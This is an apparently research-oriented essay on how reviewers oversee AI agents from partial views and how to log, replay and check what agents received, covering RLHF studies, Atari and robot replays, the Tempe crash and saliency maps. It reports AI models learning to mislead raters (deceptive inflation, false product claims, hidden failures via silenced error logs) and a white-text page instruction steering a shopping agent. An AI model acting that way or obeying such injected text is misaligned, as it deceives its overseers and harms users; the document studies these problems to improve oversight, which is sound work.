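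Two runs also share a log in the NumPy task, but there the other runs resolve the ambiguity. The value of stopping after installing Python follows from three runs the reviewer can identify with certainty: doing nothing, failing visibly without Python, and failing visibly after installing it. Once that value is known, the rating of the silent log gives the value of a quiet success. In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of every change to the values that some assignment of points to states could produce and that averages to zero under the reviewer's belief for each view.

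With real people, the harder part is knowing what they believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause small errors in the inferred values, but their proof covers only cases without ambiguity. They also concede that nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these sequences with features, such as how strongly the reviewer believes that the hand grasped the ball. If the trainer knows the reviewer believed a fake grasp was real, approval of it is evidence that the reviewer likes real grasps. The ambiguity disappears if the reviewer's beliefs across all the views are varied enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply the features, but their paper is purely theoretical.

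### Cheap views and full ones

The other option is to show reviewers more of what the agent perceived, at least some of the time. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies a similar choice between many cheap judgments and a few reliable ones on yes-or-no language tasks. Some of the methods it studies train on both kinds. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing partial and full views in a similar way.

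Suppose that, in the first CUDA setting, reviewers fully inspect a random share f of the silent logs, and training averages the ratings. A hidden failure gets −5 when they inspect it and −2 otherwise, so its average rating is −2 − 3f. This is lower than the −4 for an honest failure only when f exceeds two thirds. In practice, inspecting a smaller share might be enough, since a reviewer who keeps finding hidden failures will become more suspicious of the logs they don't inspect.

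Fixing the log would take less work than full inspections. Every command returns a code that shows whether it succeeded, and discarding the error messages doesn't change that code. Listing each command with its code would add only one short line per command, and would let the reviewer distinguish all the runs they confuse in both examples. Like the white lines in the grasping task, the code adds the one missing fact that affects the rating. Before turning to full inspections, a designer should therefore look for pairs of runs that look alike but differ greatly in value, and ask what small addition would distinguish them. If there is no such addition, the designer might ask the agent about the hidden facts, though this raises other problems.

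Even in theory, giving a human more information doesn't always help. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI that wants what is best for a human and decides whether to defer to them. If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI always has reason to defer. If the human knows less than that, giving them more information can give the AI reason to defer less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) identifies three separate incentives for an assistant to interfere with what a human observes, even when it shares the human's goals. However, there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole avoids interference. Both results are about idealized players, so we can infer little from them about any particular display.

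A more practical problem is that reviewers may not take in what is on the screen. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison can be hard because the two options are nearly equal, or because the difference between them is large but hard to notice. Either way, the choices split about evenly, and standard training concludes that the options are nearly equal. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one option over the other are

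ℓ = η + β × Δ

where Δ is the true difference in value, β is how much attention the difference gets, and η is any habitual leaning, such as a preference for confident answers. The choices alone can't separate the three, so a small Δ examined closely looks the same as a large Δ that hardly anyone noticed. The number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/(β²Δ²), so halving the attention quadruples it. Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, the better option wins a majority in every pairing, but because one pair gets ten times as much attention as another, the fitted scores put the second-best option first.

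Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes contained more circular patterns (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than chance would produce, and giving each model a single score can't explain these. Uneven attention would cause such circles, but so would voters who want different things. Xing also analyzed a set of perceptual comparisons with recorded response times, which gave information about the size of a difference that the choices did not. Recording how long reviewers take is therefore a useful and easy addition to any review display.

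### Tests with real raters

In the clearest experiment with real people, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *RLHS*) trained small language models as shopping assistants for customers who couldn't see the products' features. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. Another language model gave the ratings during training. Then 200 people each used one of the two assistants, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant twice. Buyers learned between the two ratings whether the product was what they needed.

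| Assistant trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome | True utility (−1 to 1) | Regretted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost the same. The first assistant's advice was on average worse than buying nothing, which would have given the customer a utility of 0. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. This fits the pattern of deceptive inflation, and giving the rater a fuller view largely prevented it. The experiment doesn't show that human ratings would have trained the models the same way, because people only tested the finished assistants.

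An earlier and more widely discussed experiment, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), is harder to interpret. People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted a larger share of their wrong answers. When RLHF used a scoring rule trained on Chatbot Arena votes, people went from accepting 46.7% of wrong answers about stories to accepting 70.2%. For programs, people's overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

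In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious flaws in the training setup. The automated judge that scored the answers never saw the story, and the model saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore teach the model to sound right but could hardly teach it to answer correctly. When they gave both the full story, and switched to a newer model that could fit it, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study.

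The original result is therefore weak evidence about normal training. In a further run, the critics used the newer model and again withheld the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the score no longer rose while accuracy fell. This makes the original result harder to use even as an extreme example of judging from a partial view.

The programming result has held up somewhat better, though the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. In that experiment, Wen and colleagues based the training reward on only the two easiest tests for each program, because their human judges also relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Some of the trained models' programs passed every test the judges wrote and were still wrong. The judges could read all of the code and run it as they liked, so they lacked time, and a display that showed them more would not have given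 them more of it.

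## Recording and replaying what reached the agent

A display can add a missing fact only if someone has recorded it. The procedure is much the same for every kind of agent:

1. Log the input after all processing, just before it enters the agent's model.
2. Stamp each input with the time, the step number and the action that followed it.
3. Keep whatever the processing removed, in a separate file.
4. Replay the logged input beside a view of the full scene, with both on the same clock.

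Without the first step, a reviewer has to work out the agent's input from an ordinary video, which requires knowing every setting of the processing software. The stamp matters because an action responds to the input before it and affects the input after it. If the log is off by one step, a robot may seem to brake before the obstacle comes into view. The removed material helps a reviewer distinguish information the processing removed from information no sensor picked up.

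Such logs needn't be large. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) recorded an agent playing a game based on Doom. It saved the agent's input image, action probabilities and memory at every step, along with its true position, orientation and health. A run of up to 525 steps took about 30 megabytes, and the recording required no changes to the agent or the game.

One way to check a log is to feed the recorded inputs back to the agent in order, from the start of the run. An agent that always takes its highest-rated action should repeat every action. If it doesn't, the log is probably missing something that reached the agent.

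### Game players

Atari games draw frames 160 pixels wide and 210 high. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues converted each frame to grayscale, halved its width and height, and cropped it to 80 by 80 pixels. The crop discarded 25 of the remaining 105 rows, nearly a quarter of the picture. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) notes that its own processing, which produces images of 84 by 84 pixels, removes the score display in most games. A reviewer watching the normal video might think such an agent is playing cautiously because it is ahead, even though it can't see the score.

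The size of the image doesn't tell a reviewer what is missing. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses 84 by 84 pixels but squeezes the whole frame into them, which keeps every region and makes everything look squat. It converts red, green and blue values to gray with a standard formula:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

A pure red (255, 0, 0) and a medium green (0, 130, 0) both become 76 in grayscale. If only color distinguishes a harmless object from a dangerous one, the agent may be unable to tell them apart.

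These agents also skip frames. They usually get one new image for every four frames of the game, stacked with the three images before it, as in *JAXtari* (2026). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agent every third frame of Space Invaders because the game's blinking lasers were invisible at every fourth, as Huang (2016) recalls in a forum thread, *Invisible lasers in Space Invaders under frame_skip=4*. Anyone watching the video would have seen the lasers. To avoid missing blinking objects, researchers now usually merge the last two of the four frames, keeping the higher value for each pixel. The merged image may never have appeared on screen, so a frame of the video can't stand in for it.

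An agent's input can also come from earlier than the moment shown in the video. In one phase of training on the game Montezuma's Revenge, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* adds a fifth image to the agent's input, taken from the last time the agent received a reward.

Heavy processing can leave the important information intact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016) shrank its frames to 80 by 60 gray pixels, tested them on people, and found that they still contained enough information to play successfully. Reviewers could run the same kind of test. If a person can do the task from the agent's input, missing input is unlikely to explain the agent's failure.

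### Robots

A robot's camera leaves out much of the scene before any software processes the image. The camera on Pepper, the humanoid robot that Wang and colleagues used to test ways of marking a robot's field of view, covers 54.4 degrees horizontally, which is a strip about one meter wide at a distance of one meter (2 × tan 27.2° ≈ 1.03). Vertically it covers 44.6 degrees, compared with about 160 for a person, so it may capture only one or two shelves of a rack that an onlooker sees all at once.

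A wedge drawn from these angles can still cover more than the robot received, because a box may hide a cup that lies inside the wedge. The replay should therefore include the camera image.

Because images reach the policy after a delay, each one needs two time stamps, one for when the sensor captured it and one for when the policy received it. A car going 45 miles per hour travels two meters in a tenth of a second. If the delay is that long, a reviewer who matches each action to the scene at the moment of action will be off by two meters about how far away a parked car was in the image the policy was using.

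In the experiment, 41 people wore augmented-reality headsets and assembled a model airplane, which required four objects from the robot's table. They asked the robot for an object if they thought it could see it, and otherwise said they would get it themselves. They never learned whether their answers were right. Everyone made one judgment with no marker, one with virtually deepened eye sockets, and one with small blocks beside the robot's eyes. For the last judgment, about half of them saw panels stretching from the eyes to the table, and the rest saw blocks standing on the table.

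| Marker | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s |
| Small blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 s |

Two of the objects were always in the robot's view, one was in view half the time, and one never was. If the objects were spread evenly across the markers, someone who always assumed the robot could see the object would score about 63%, which is close to the 66% scored without a marker.

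The ranking of the markers is less certain than the percentages suggest. Each person made one judgment, so 95% means that one of 20 people was wrong, and 81% means that four of 21 were. The small blocks beat the no-marker condition by only two people. The follow-up tests also compare each result with random guessing, but comparing it with the no-marker result would be more useful.

The panels were meant to block off what the robot couldn't see. But the headset can only add light to a scene, so the panels looked semi-transparent and the objects behind them seemed to be lit up. The four participants who answered wrongly with the panels took them for two beams of vision coming from the robot's eyes. They concluded that the robot could see the objects behind the panels but not the ones between them, when the opposite was true. Their confidence averaged 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.57 for people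 who answered wrongly without a marker.

Wang and colleagues suggest using either headsets that can show opaque objects or rectangular blocks that don't look like beams. On an ordinary screen, the designer can black out whatever was outside the agent's view. It would still be wise to ask a few people what they think the marking means.

### Computer-use agents

A computer-use agent may receive a page as a picture, text, or both. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test suite for such agents, supports all three options and uses screenshots alone for its main results. The text is often an accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that browsers and operating systems produce for screen readers and similar aids. Each entry describes one element, including its type and state, such as whether a box is checked. The tree is much shorter than the page's code. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives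 the example of a form field that takes more than 100 lines of code but only a few lines of the tree.

The tree often lacks things that a person can see. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that, in the newer collection of app screens it examined, 43% of the elements that needed a description had none, and the figure for input controls was 73%. An agent that relies on the tree may get a nameless button where a person sees a magnifying glass. The gap is somewhat smaller in practice than these figures suggest, because a nearby label or hint sometimes supplies the name.

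Developers then trim the tree further. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prints a rich and a simple version of the tree for the same page of a shop's control panel. Only the rich version shows that the "All Store Views" button opens a menu. The software in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) removes elements that are off-screen, hidden or covered.

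Such filters depend on correct labels. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows one wiki page as code, as a tree and as a screenshot. Two links that appear in the screenshot lack the "visible" label in the tree, so a filter that relied on this label would hide them from the agent.

An agent that reads the page's code may instead receive more than a person would notice. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that the code can expose text that is hidden from people, off-screen or easy to overlook. Suppose a shop's page contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to add an extended warranty. The agent adds the warranty, and a reviewer who has only a screenshot can't see why.

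Even a screenshot of the page may differ from the one the agent received. The agent in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) receives screenshots with added numbers that match entries in the tree, and its instructions warn that some entries may not appear in the picture. The log should therefore contain the exact text and image the agent received. The viewer can then highlight any text in the agent's input that isn't visible on the page.

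### Language agents

Agents that work mostly through text, such as coding assistants, lose information in two further ways. The first is truncation. Suppose an agent opens a server log of 5,000 lines, but the software around the model passes on only the first and last 200 lines. The only error is on line 2,300, so the agent reports that the log is clean. A reviewer who opens the full log will find the error and may suspect that the agent hid it.

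The reviewer needs to know which log lines reached the model and whether the model received a notice that some were missing. If it did, it could have requested the rest, so calling the log clean was careless. Otherwise, its report looks like an honest mistake.

The second is summarizing. When a session grows too long for the model, the software may replace the older part with a summary, often written by a model. Suppose the user says early on not to touch the billing folder, the summary omits this, and the agent edits the folder forty steps later. The reviewer's transcript still contains the instruction, so the edit looks like disobedience.

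To catch this, reviewers need a log that keeps the complete text of every call to the model, including the summaries, alongside the original messages. Consecutive calls mostly repeat each other, so the log can store only the changes if the software can rebuild each call exactly. A log viewer could then shade every passage that was no longer in the agent's input at the step under review. The billing instruction would appear shaded at the step where the agent edits the folder.

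### Replay tools for reinforcement learning

Researchers have built several viewers that link what a trained agent received to what it did. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two of the best known, DQNViz and DRLViz, as debugging tools for experts.

*DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) helps reviewers find patterns in long training runs of the game Breakout. The tool writes each action as a digit, with 2 for right and 3 for left. A reviewer can search 25,000 steps for a pattern such as thirty left moves in a row, then replay the video of each occurrence. This is a good way to find out how often an agent does something and when it started doing so.

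DQNViz also marks random actions. Agents in training usually take some actions at random to explore, 5% of them in this case. The *DQNViz* slides show random actions interrupting a deliberate move and causing the agent to lose a life. Without the mark, a reviewer would mistake a random action for the agent's choice, so any log of an agent in training should record whether each action was random or chosen by the agent.

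DRLViz is for agents with a memory. Its agent has to collect four items in a fixed order while seeing only what is in front of it. DRLViz plays the agent's 112-by-64-pixel images beside its action probabilities, a map of its path, and a chart of the 128 numbers in its memory. A reviewer can see what was in view when the agent turned, and what changed in its memory when an item appeared.

Jaunet and colleagues had three experts try it. One noticed the agent turning right about 15 times in a row, replayed the images, and found that it was stuck in a dead end, which it later entered again. The expert concluded that the agent hadn't stored the dead end in its memory.

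Another expert saw the agent pass the fourth item before collecting the second. The item was in the image, but a heat map overlaid on it showed no response to the item, and the agent's memory didn't visibly change. The expert first guessed that the agent hadn't perceived the item. The agent did respond to it later, after collecting the other three, and the expert then decided that it had ignored the item on purpose. The replay had shown only that the item was in the image the agent received. Jaunet and colleagues rightly treat such conclusions as hypotheses to test outside the tool.

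DRLViz's uncertainty readout could be misleading. It shows one minus the variance of the agent's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure). With five actions, a completely certain agent has a variance of only 0.16, so it would score 0.84 and look very unsure unless the software rescales the result.

Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020), in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, object that researchers debug agents using representations different from the ones the agents receive. An agent that balances a pendulum, for example, receives three numbers: the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle, and its speed of rotation. Their tool, Vizarel, plots these numbers over time and shows a picture of the pendulum at whichever step the reviewer points to. It also maps the agent's stored experiences as dots, which are larger where the agent's estimates of future reward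 were further off. A reviewer can use the tool to find situations the agent misjudges and see what led up to them. The paper walks through an example but doesn't test the tool on users.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, asked Uber for a playback of the car's sensor data. A still that KQED published shows distance bands ahead of the car, the mapped lanes and the car's path. Investigators turned the playback into a timeline, published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system's first classification of the woman came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance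 with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
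| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored where the object had been, so it usually treated the object as stationary. If the classification then stayed the same, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. So although the woman was walking across the road, the software never predicted that she would cross. It had a category for pedestrians, but its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

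At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second without alerting the operator, a delay Uber had built in out of concern about false alarms. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down, toward where her phone was, until about a second before impact. She took the wheel at 0.02 seconds, with the car going 39 miles per hour.

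The car received signals from the woman for more than five seconds, so missing input doesn't explain the crash. The car misclassified her and predicted her path poorly, partly because of rules its designers had chosen. A replay that labeled her "pedestrian" throughout would have hidden these errors, so a replay viewer should show the system's own label at each moment.

In the ordinary forward camera video, by contrast, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. A reviewer who had only this video might conclude that the car had no earlier sign of her, and would probably also judge the operator too leniently. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

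The record also had weaknesses. Uber supplied it, and investigators could check the car's movements against data from Volvo's own modules, but they couldn't confirm the classifications that way. A slight communication delay also made it unclear whether the planned slowdown began before the operator took over. Separate time stamps for the decision to slow down and for the brakes' response might have settled that.

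Because the sensor data survived, Uber could also run them through newer software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, Uber reported that the September 2018 version would have correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before. That version kept an object's history when its classification changed, but it also handled emergencies differently and included other changes. Rerunning the data with only the history rule changed would have shown much more clearly whether the old rule was to blame.

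## Making a saliency overlay and checking what it claims

A recording of the agent's input shows what reached the agent, but not which parts of it changed what the agent did. Many displays try to show this with a saliency map, a heat map over the input that marks the regions to which the agent's output is most sensitive. The map shows how the output responds to one particular kind of change in the input. Reviewers can easily read too much into it because, laid over a replay in color, it looks a lot like a picture of the agent's attention.

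### Blurring a patch and rerunning the agent

Greydanus and colleagues developed one of the best-known methods for agents that play Atari games. It works on one frame at a time:

1. Run the agent on the recorded frame and note the score it gives each action. The agent converts these scores into the probabilities with which it picks its actions.
2. Blur a small patch of the frame and leave the rest alone.
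3. Run the agent on the altered frame and note the new scores.
4. Take half the squared change in the scores. This is the brightness of the patch.
5. Repeat this across the frame, then enlarge the resulting grid to the frame's full size.

The blur has soft edges. Let I be the frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the center of the patch and fades to 0 around it. Pixel by pixel, the altered frame is

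I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

If action a has the score u_a on the original frame and u′_a on the altered one, the brightness is

S = ½ × Σ (u_a − u′_a)², summed over all actions a

Suppose an agent with two actions gives them scores of 2.0 and 0.5. Blurring the ball changes these to 1.2 and 1.1, and blurring the displayed game score changes them to 1.9 and 0.5:

Ball: ½ × (0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.5

Displayed score: ½ × (0.1² + 0²) = 0.005

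The ball is 100 times as bright as the displayed score in the overlay, although blurring it moved the action scores only ten times as far. Brightness depends on the square of that change, so weak influences tend to vanish from the overlay. Blurring the ball lowers the probability of the first action from 82% to 52%, and blurring the displayed score lowers it to 80%.

The formula can also brighten a patch when blurring it has no effect on the agent's behavior. Adding the same amount to every action score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the agent behaves exactly as before. But if blurring a patch shifted both scores equally, to 3.0 and 1.5, the patch would get a brightness of 1.0, twice that of the ball.

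Testing every pixel of an 80-by-80 frame would take 6,400 runs. Greydanus and colleagues tested one point for every 5-by-5 patch, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 runs per frame, plus one on the original. One of their 2,000-frame videos therefore takes more than half a million runs, which is practical for a small game-playing network but not for a large model.

### What other maps measure

| Map | What brightness measures | Runs per frame | What it can miss |
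|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Change in the action scores when a patch loses detail | 257 for an 80-by-80 frame | Plain areas, which look the same when blurred |
| Gradient | Change in an output for a tiny change in each pixel | One forward, one backward | Inputs whose effect has leveled off |
| Object | Change in the chosen action's value when an object disappears | One per object, plus one | Anything the object detector doesn't find |
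| Attention | Weight the network gives a region when it combines information | One | Whether the information affected the action |
| Relevance propagation | A region's share of the output, traced back layer by layer | One forward, at least one backward | What the agent would do without the region |

Gradient maps take little compute, but they measure the effect of tiny pixel changes, which may not be meaningful changes to the scene. Suppose a car's tendency to brake rises with the number of red pixels in a traffic light and levels off at 50. If the light covers 200 pixels, changing one has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though the light is why the car brakes.

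Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, introduced object maps because they found gradient maps too vague to interpret. Their software finds each object in the frame and paints over it with the background color. With Q as the agent's estimate of the future reward from its chosen action, the object's saliency is

w = Q(with the object) − Q(without it)

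The values in this map are signed, so they show whether an object raises or lowers the agent's expected reward. If a ghost lowers Ms. Pac-Man's expected reward from 14 to 10, then w = −4. A blur map would show only that the ghost matters. The paper counts two runs per object, but one run on the original frame can be reused for every object.

Relevance propagation divides the output among the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. If two units contributed to an output of 10 in the ratio 3 to 1, they get 7.5 and 2.5. The software then divides these amounts among the units in the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same at every layer.

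*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance propagation as its main method, partly because it gave the sharpest maps. In a custom version of Pong, the gradient and blur maps put more than 60% of their brightness on the background, while relevance propagation put much more on the balls and paddles. This makes the maps easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, because an agent may really be using the background.

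### Choices that change the picture

Someone who makes a blur map has to choose the size of the blur. A small blur may leave a large object recognizable, and a large one may cover two objects at once. Blurring a plain sky doesn't change its color, so a blur map won't reveal that an agent relies on that color, whatever size of blur is used.

Covering patches with a solid color raises other problems. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested whether maps pick out the pixels that matter. They hid the whole frame, uncovered it 84 pixels at a time from the brightest on the map to the dimmest, and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned. The table gives the results for the estimated reward of a Pac-Man agent, with higher numbers meaning a faster return.

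| Map made with | Frame hidden with black | Frame hidden with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Blur | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random map, for comparison | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The black-square map did very well in the test that hid the frame with black, but worse than a random map in the test that used noise. The gray-square map scored 2.98 with noise but only about as well as a random map with black. These maps therefore largely show how the agent reacts to black or gray squares. The blur map was close to random in both tests. The results vary a lot between frames, and these agents were of a different type from the ones Greydanus and colleagues studied, but the results are a good reason not to trust a blur map just because it looks convincing.

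Display software may also normalize each frame's map separately, so that its brightest spot gets full color. If the displayed score had the highest value in a frame, at only 0.005, it would look as bright as the ball did at 0.5. To compare moments, a reviewer needs one fixed scale for the whole run.

Whoever makes the map must also decide which output to explain. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied produce both action scores and V, an estimate of future reward. The map for V uses ½ × (V − V′)². The team showed this map in red and the action map in blue. In Space Invaders, the overlay colored an alien blue as the agent took aim, then red as the reward approached.

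Many other agents have only Q-values, which mix expected reward with preference among actions. If covering a region changes the Q-values of two actions from 50 and 49 to 40 and 39, the agent expects less reward but still prefers the same action by the same margin. Huber and colleagues found that SARFA, a method that isolates the chosen action, never highlighted the displayed score in the maps they inspected, while all the other methods regularly did. When a map highlights the score, the agent may therefore be using it only to predict reward.

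Finally, the agent may remember earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, so their map shows what that frame adds to what the agent already remembers. As the ball approached their Pong agent, the agent's paddle was bright on the map and the ball was dark. They attributed this to the game's predictability and concluded that the agent had overfit to its opponent. However, the agent may also have relied on its memory of where the ball had been. Moving the ball would help settle this.

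The team tried to measure memory directly by shrinking the agent's memory values by 1%. The action scores changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, but the team concedes that the agent may simply be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

### Hint pixels

The best evidence for blur maps comes from a test in which the researchers knew what the maps should show. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few pixels to the top of each frame. For some agents, these pixels encoded the expert's most likely action, so the agents could copy it without looking at the game. For the control agents, the pixels were random.

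After three million frames, every agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. In all three games, the overlays showed a clear difference between the groups, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents with useful hints. The team also showed this difference to 31 students.

Reviewers face this problem whenever an agent does the right thing for a bad reason. If the researchers had scrambled the hints during play, the agents that relied on them should have failed, which would have been stronger evidence than any saliency map. But a reviewer who doesn't know about the hints wouldn't think to scramble them, and the overlay helps by suggesting where to look.

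The test was fairly easy, though, because the cue was small, always in the same place, and sufficient by itself. Passing it doesn't show that blur maps can find a cue that is spread over the whole frame or that matters only in combination with others.

Overlays also helped the team investigate why some agents played badly. The overlays for their Ms. Pac-Man agents didn't highlight the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agents weren't penalized for being caught. Anyone can verify that explanation from the reward settings, without relying on the overlay.

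### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Most researchers have not followed up their maps this way. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about agents' behavior. All 46 relied on reading bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behavior. Only three claims had further experimental support, and none of the eight from Greydanus and colleagues were among them.

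In one of the three, researchers suspected that a submarine-game agent didn't understand its oxygen gauge. They ran the agent several more times, and it mostly died of suffocation. In the other two, both from a single paper, researchers changed the games. They put an extra pellet beside Pac-Man's usual path, and the agent passed it by. They rearranged the enemies in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from its usual spot. Both results suggest that the agent had memorized a routine.

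Atrey and colleagues raise several objections to the other claims. Nothing in a saliency map corresponds to an idea such as "aiming", so the researcher has to supply it. People also tend to divide a game into objects with causes and effects, and they assume the agent does the same. The game could never produce the blurred or painted-over frames used to make the maps, so we may learn little about how the agent plays from its reaction to them.

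They also call some claims impossible to disprove, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. This seems too harsh, because one could replace the diver with a real enemy in the same place and see whether the agent responds the same way.

To test some typical claims, they used versions of two games that let them set object positions and the displayed score directly, so the game itself drew every altered frame.

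In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Good agents often dig a tunnel through one side to get the ball behind the wall. The overlay is bright at the tunnel, so many people have concluded that the agent aims for it. If so, the bright spot should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew brighter when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the pattern. The brightness evidently depended on the location as well as the tunnel, so the map doesn't support the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The test measured only brightness, not whether the agent hit the ball toward the relocated tunnel.

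Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. In the saliency overlay, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. To test this, the researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, and often died early, but the score's brightness in the overlay hardly changed.

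The map was therefore right that the score mattered, which is easy to miss in a critique of saliency maps. What it couldn't show was how the agent used the score, or which changes would do the most harm. For object maps, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was at most 0.27. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which of these correlations are statistically significant, but all of them are weak.)

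In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter, as if the agent was watching for danger. Across 1,000 frames, object maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player. Blur maps showed a weak one, in which nearer enemies were somewhat brighter, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. This relation nearly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so something else probably varied with distance during normal play. Atrey and colleagues summarize both sets of results as showing no correlation, but the blur maps support their argument better because they contain a real pattern that would have misled a careful observer.

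### Turning an overlay into a test

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses and unreliable as explanations. They suggest a standard form for claims: a certain feature is bright, so the agent has learned a certain rule, which results in a certain behavior. For a reviewer, the procedure could look like this:

1. Write the claim in that form. "The tunnel is bright, so the agent has learned to recognize tunnels and will steer the ball toward any tunnel."
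2. Change the feature in the agent's surroundings, so that the agent receives an input that could really occur. Without a simulator, edit the recorded image as realistically as possible.
3. Make a second change of similar size to something that shouldn't matter if the claim is true.
4. Write down what the agent should do in each case before running it.
5. Run the agent and compare its behavior, not just the new overlays.

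The second step is easy to get wrong because changing one thing in the scene can change others. Moving an enemy closer to the player may also block the player's route. If the agent then turns around, it could be avoiding either the enemy or the blocked route. An agent with memory may also remember an earlier version of the scene, so the reviewer should restart it for each test or restore its memory from the log.

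Random variation can also look like an effect. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) controls for this by rerunning robot policies at recorded moments with a different instruction. Everything else stays fixed, including the camera images, the robot's position, any stored history and the random noise the model uses to generate movements. The robot doesn't carry out the new actions, so both instructions are always tested in the same situation. This isolates the instruction's effect on a single decision, but measuring effects that build up over many steps requires a full rerun.

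### Does the map depend on what the agent learned?

Before testing a claim about an agent, it makes sense to check whether the saliency maps depend on the agent at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two checks and tried them on image classifiers.

The first check replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and makes a new map after each step. If the fully randomized network's map of a bird photo still looks like the original map, the map can't be showing what the trained network had learned. In the second check, researchers shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorized them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels.

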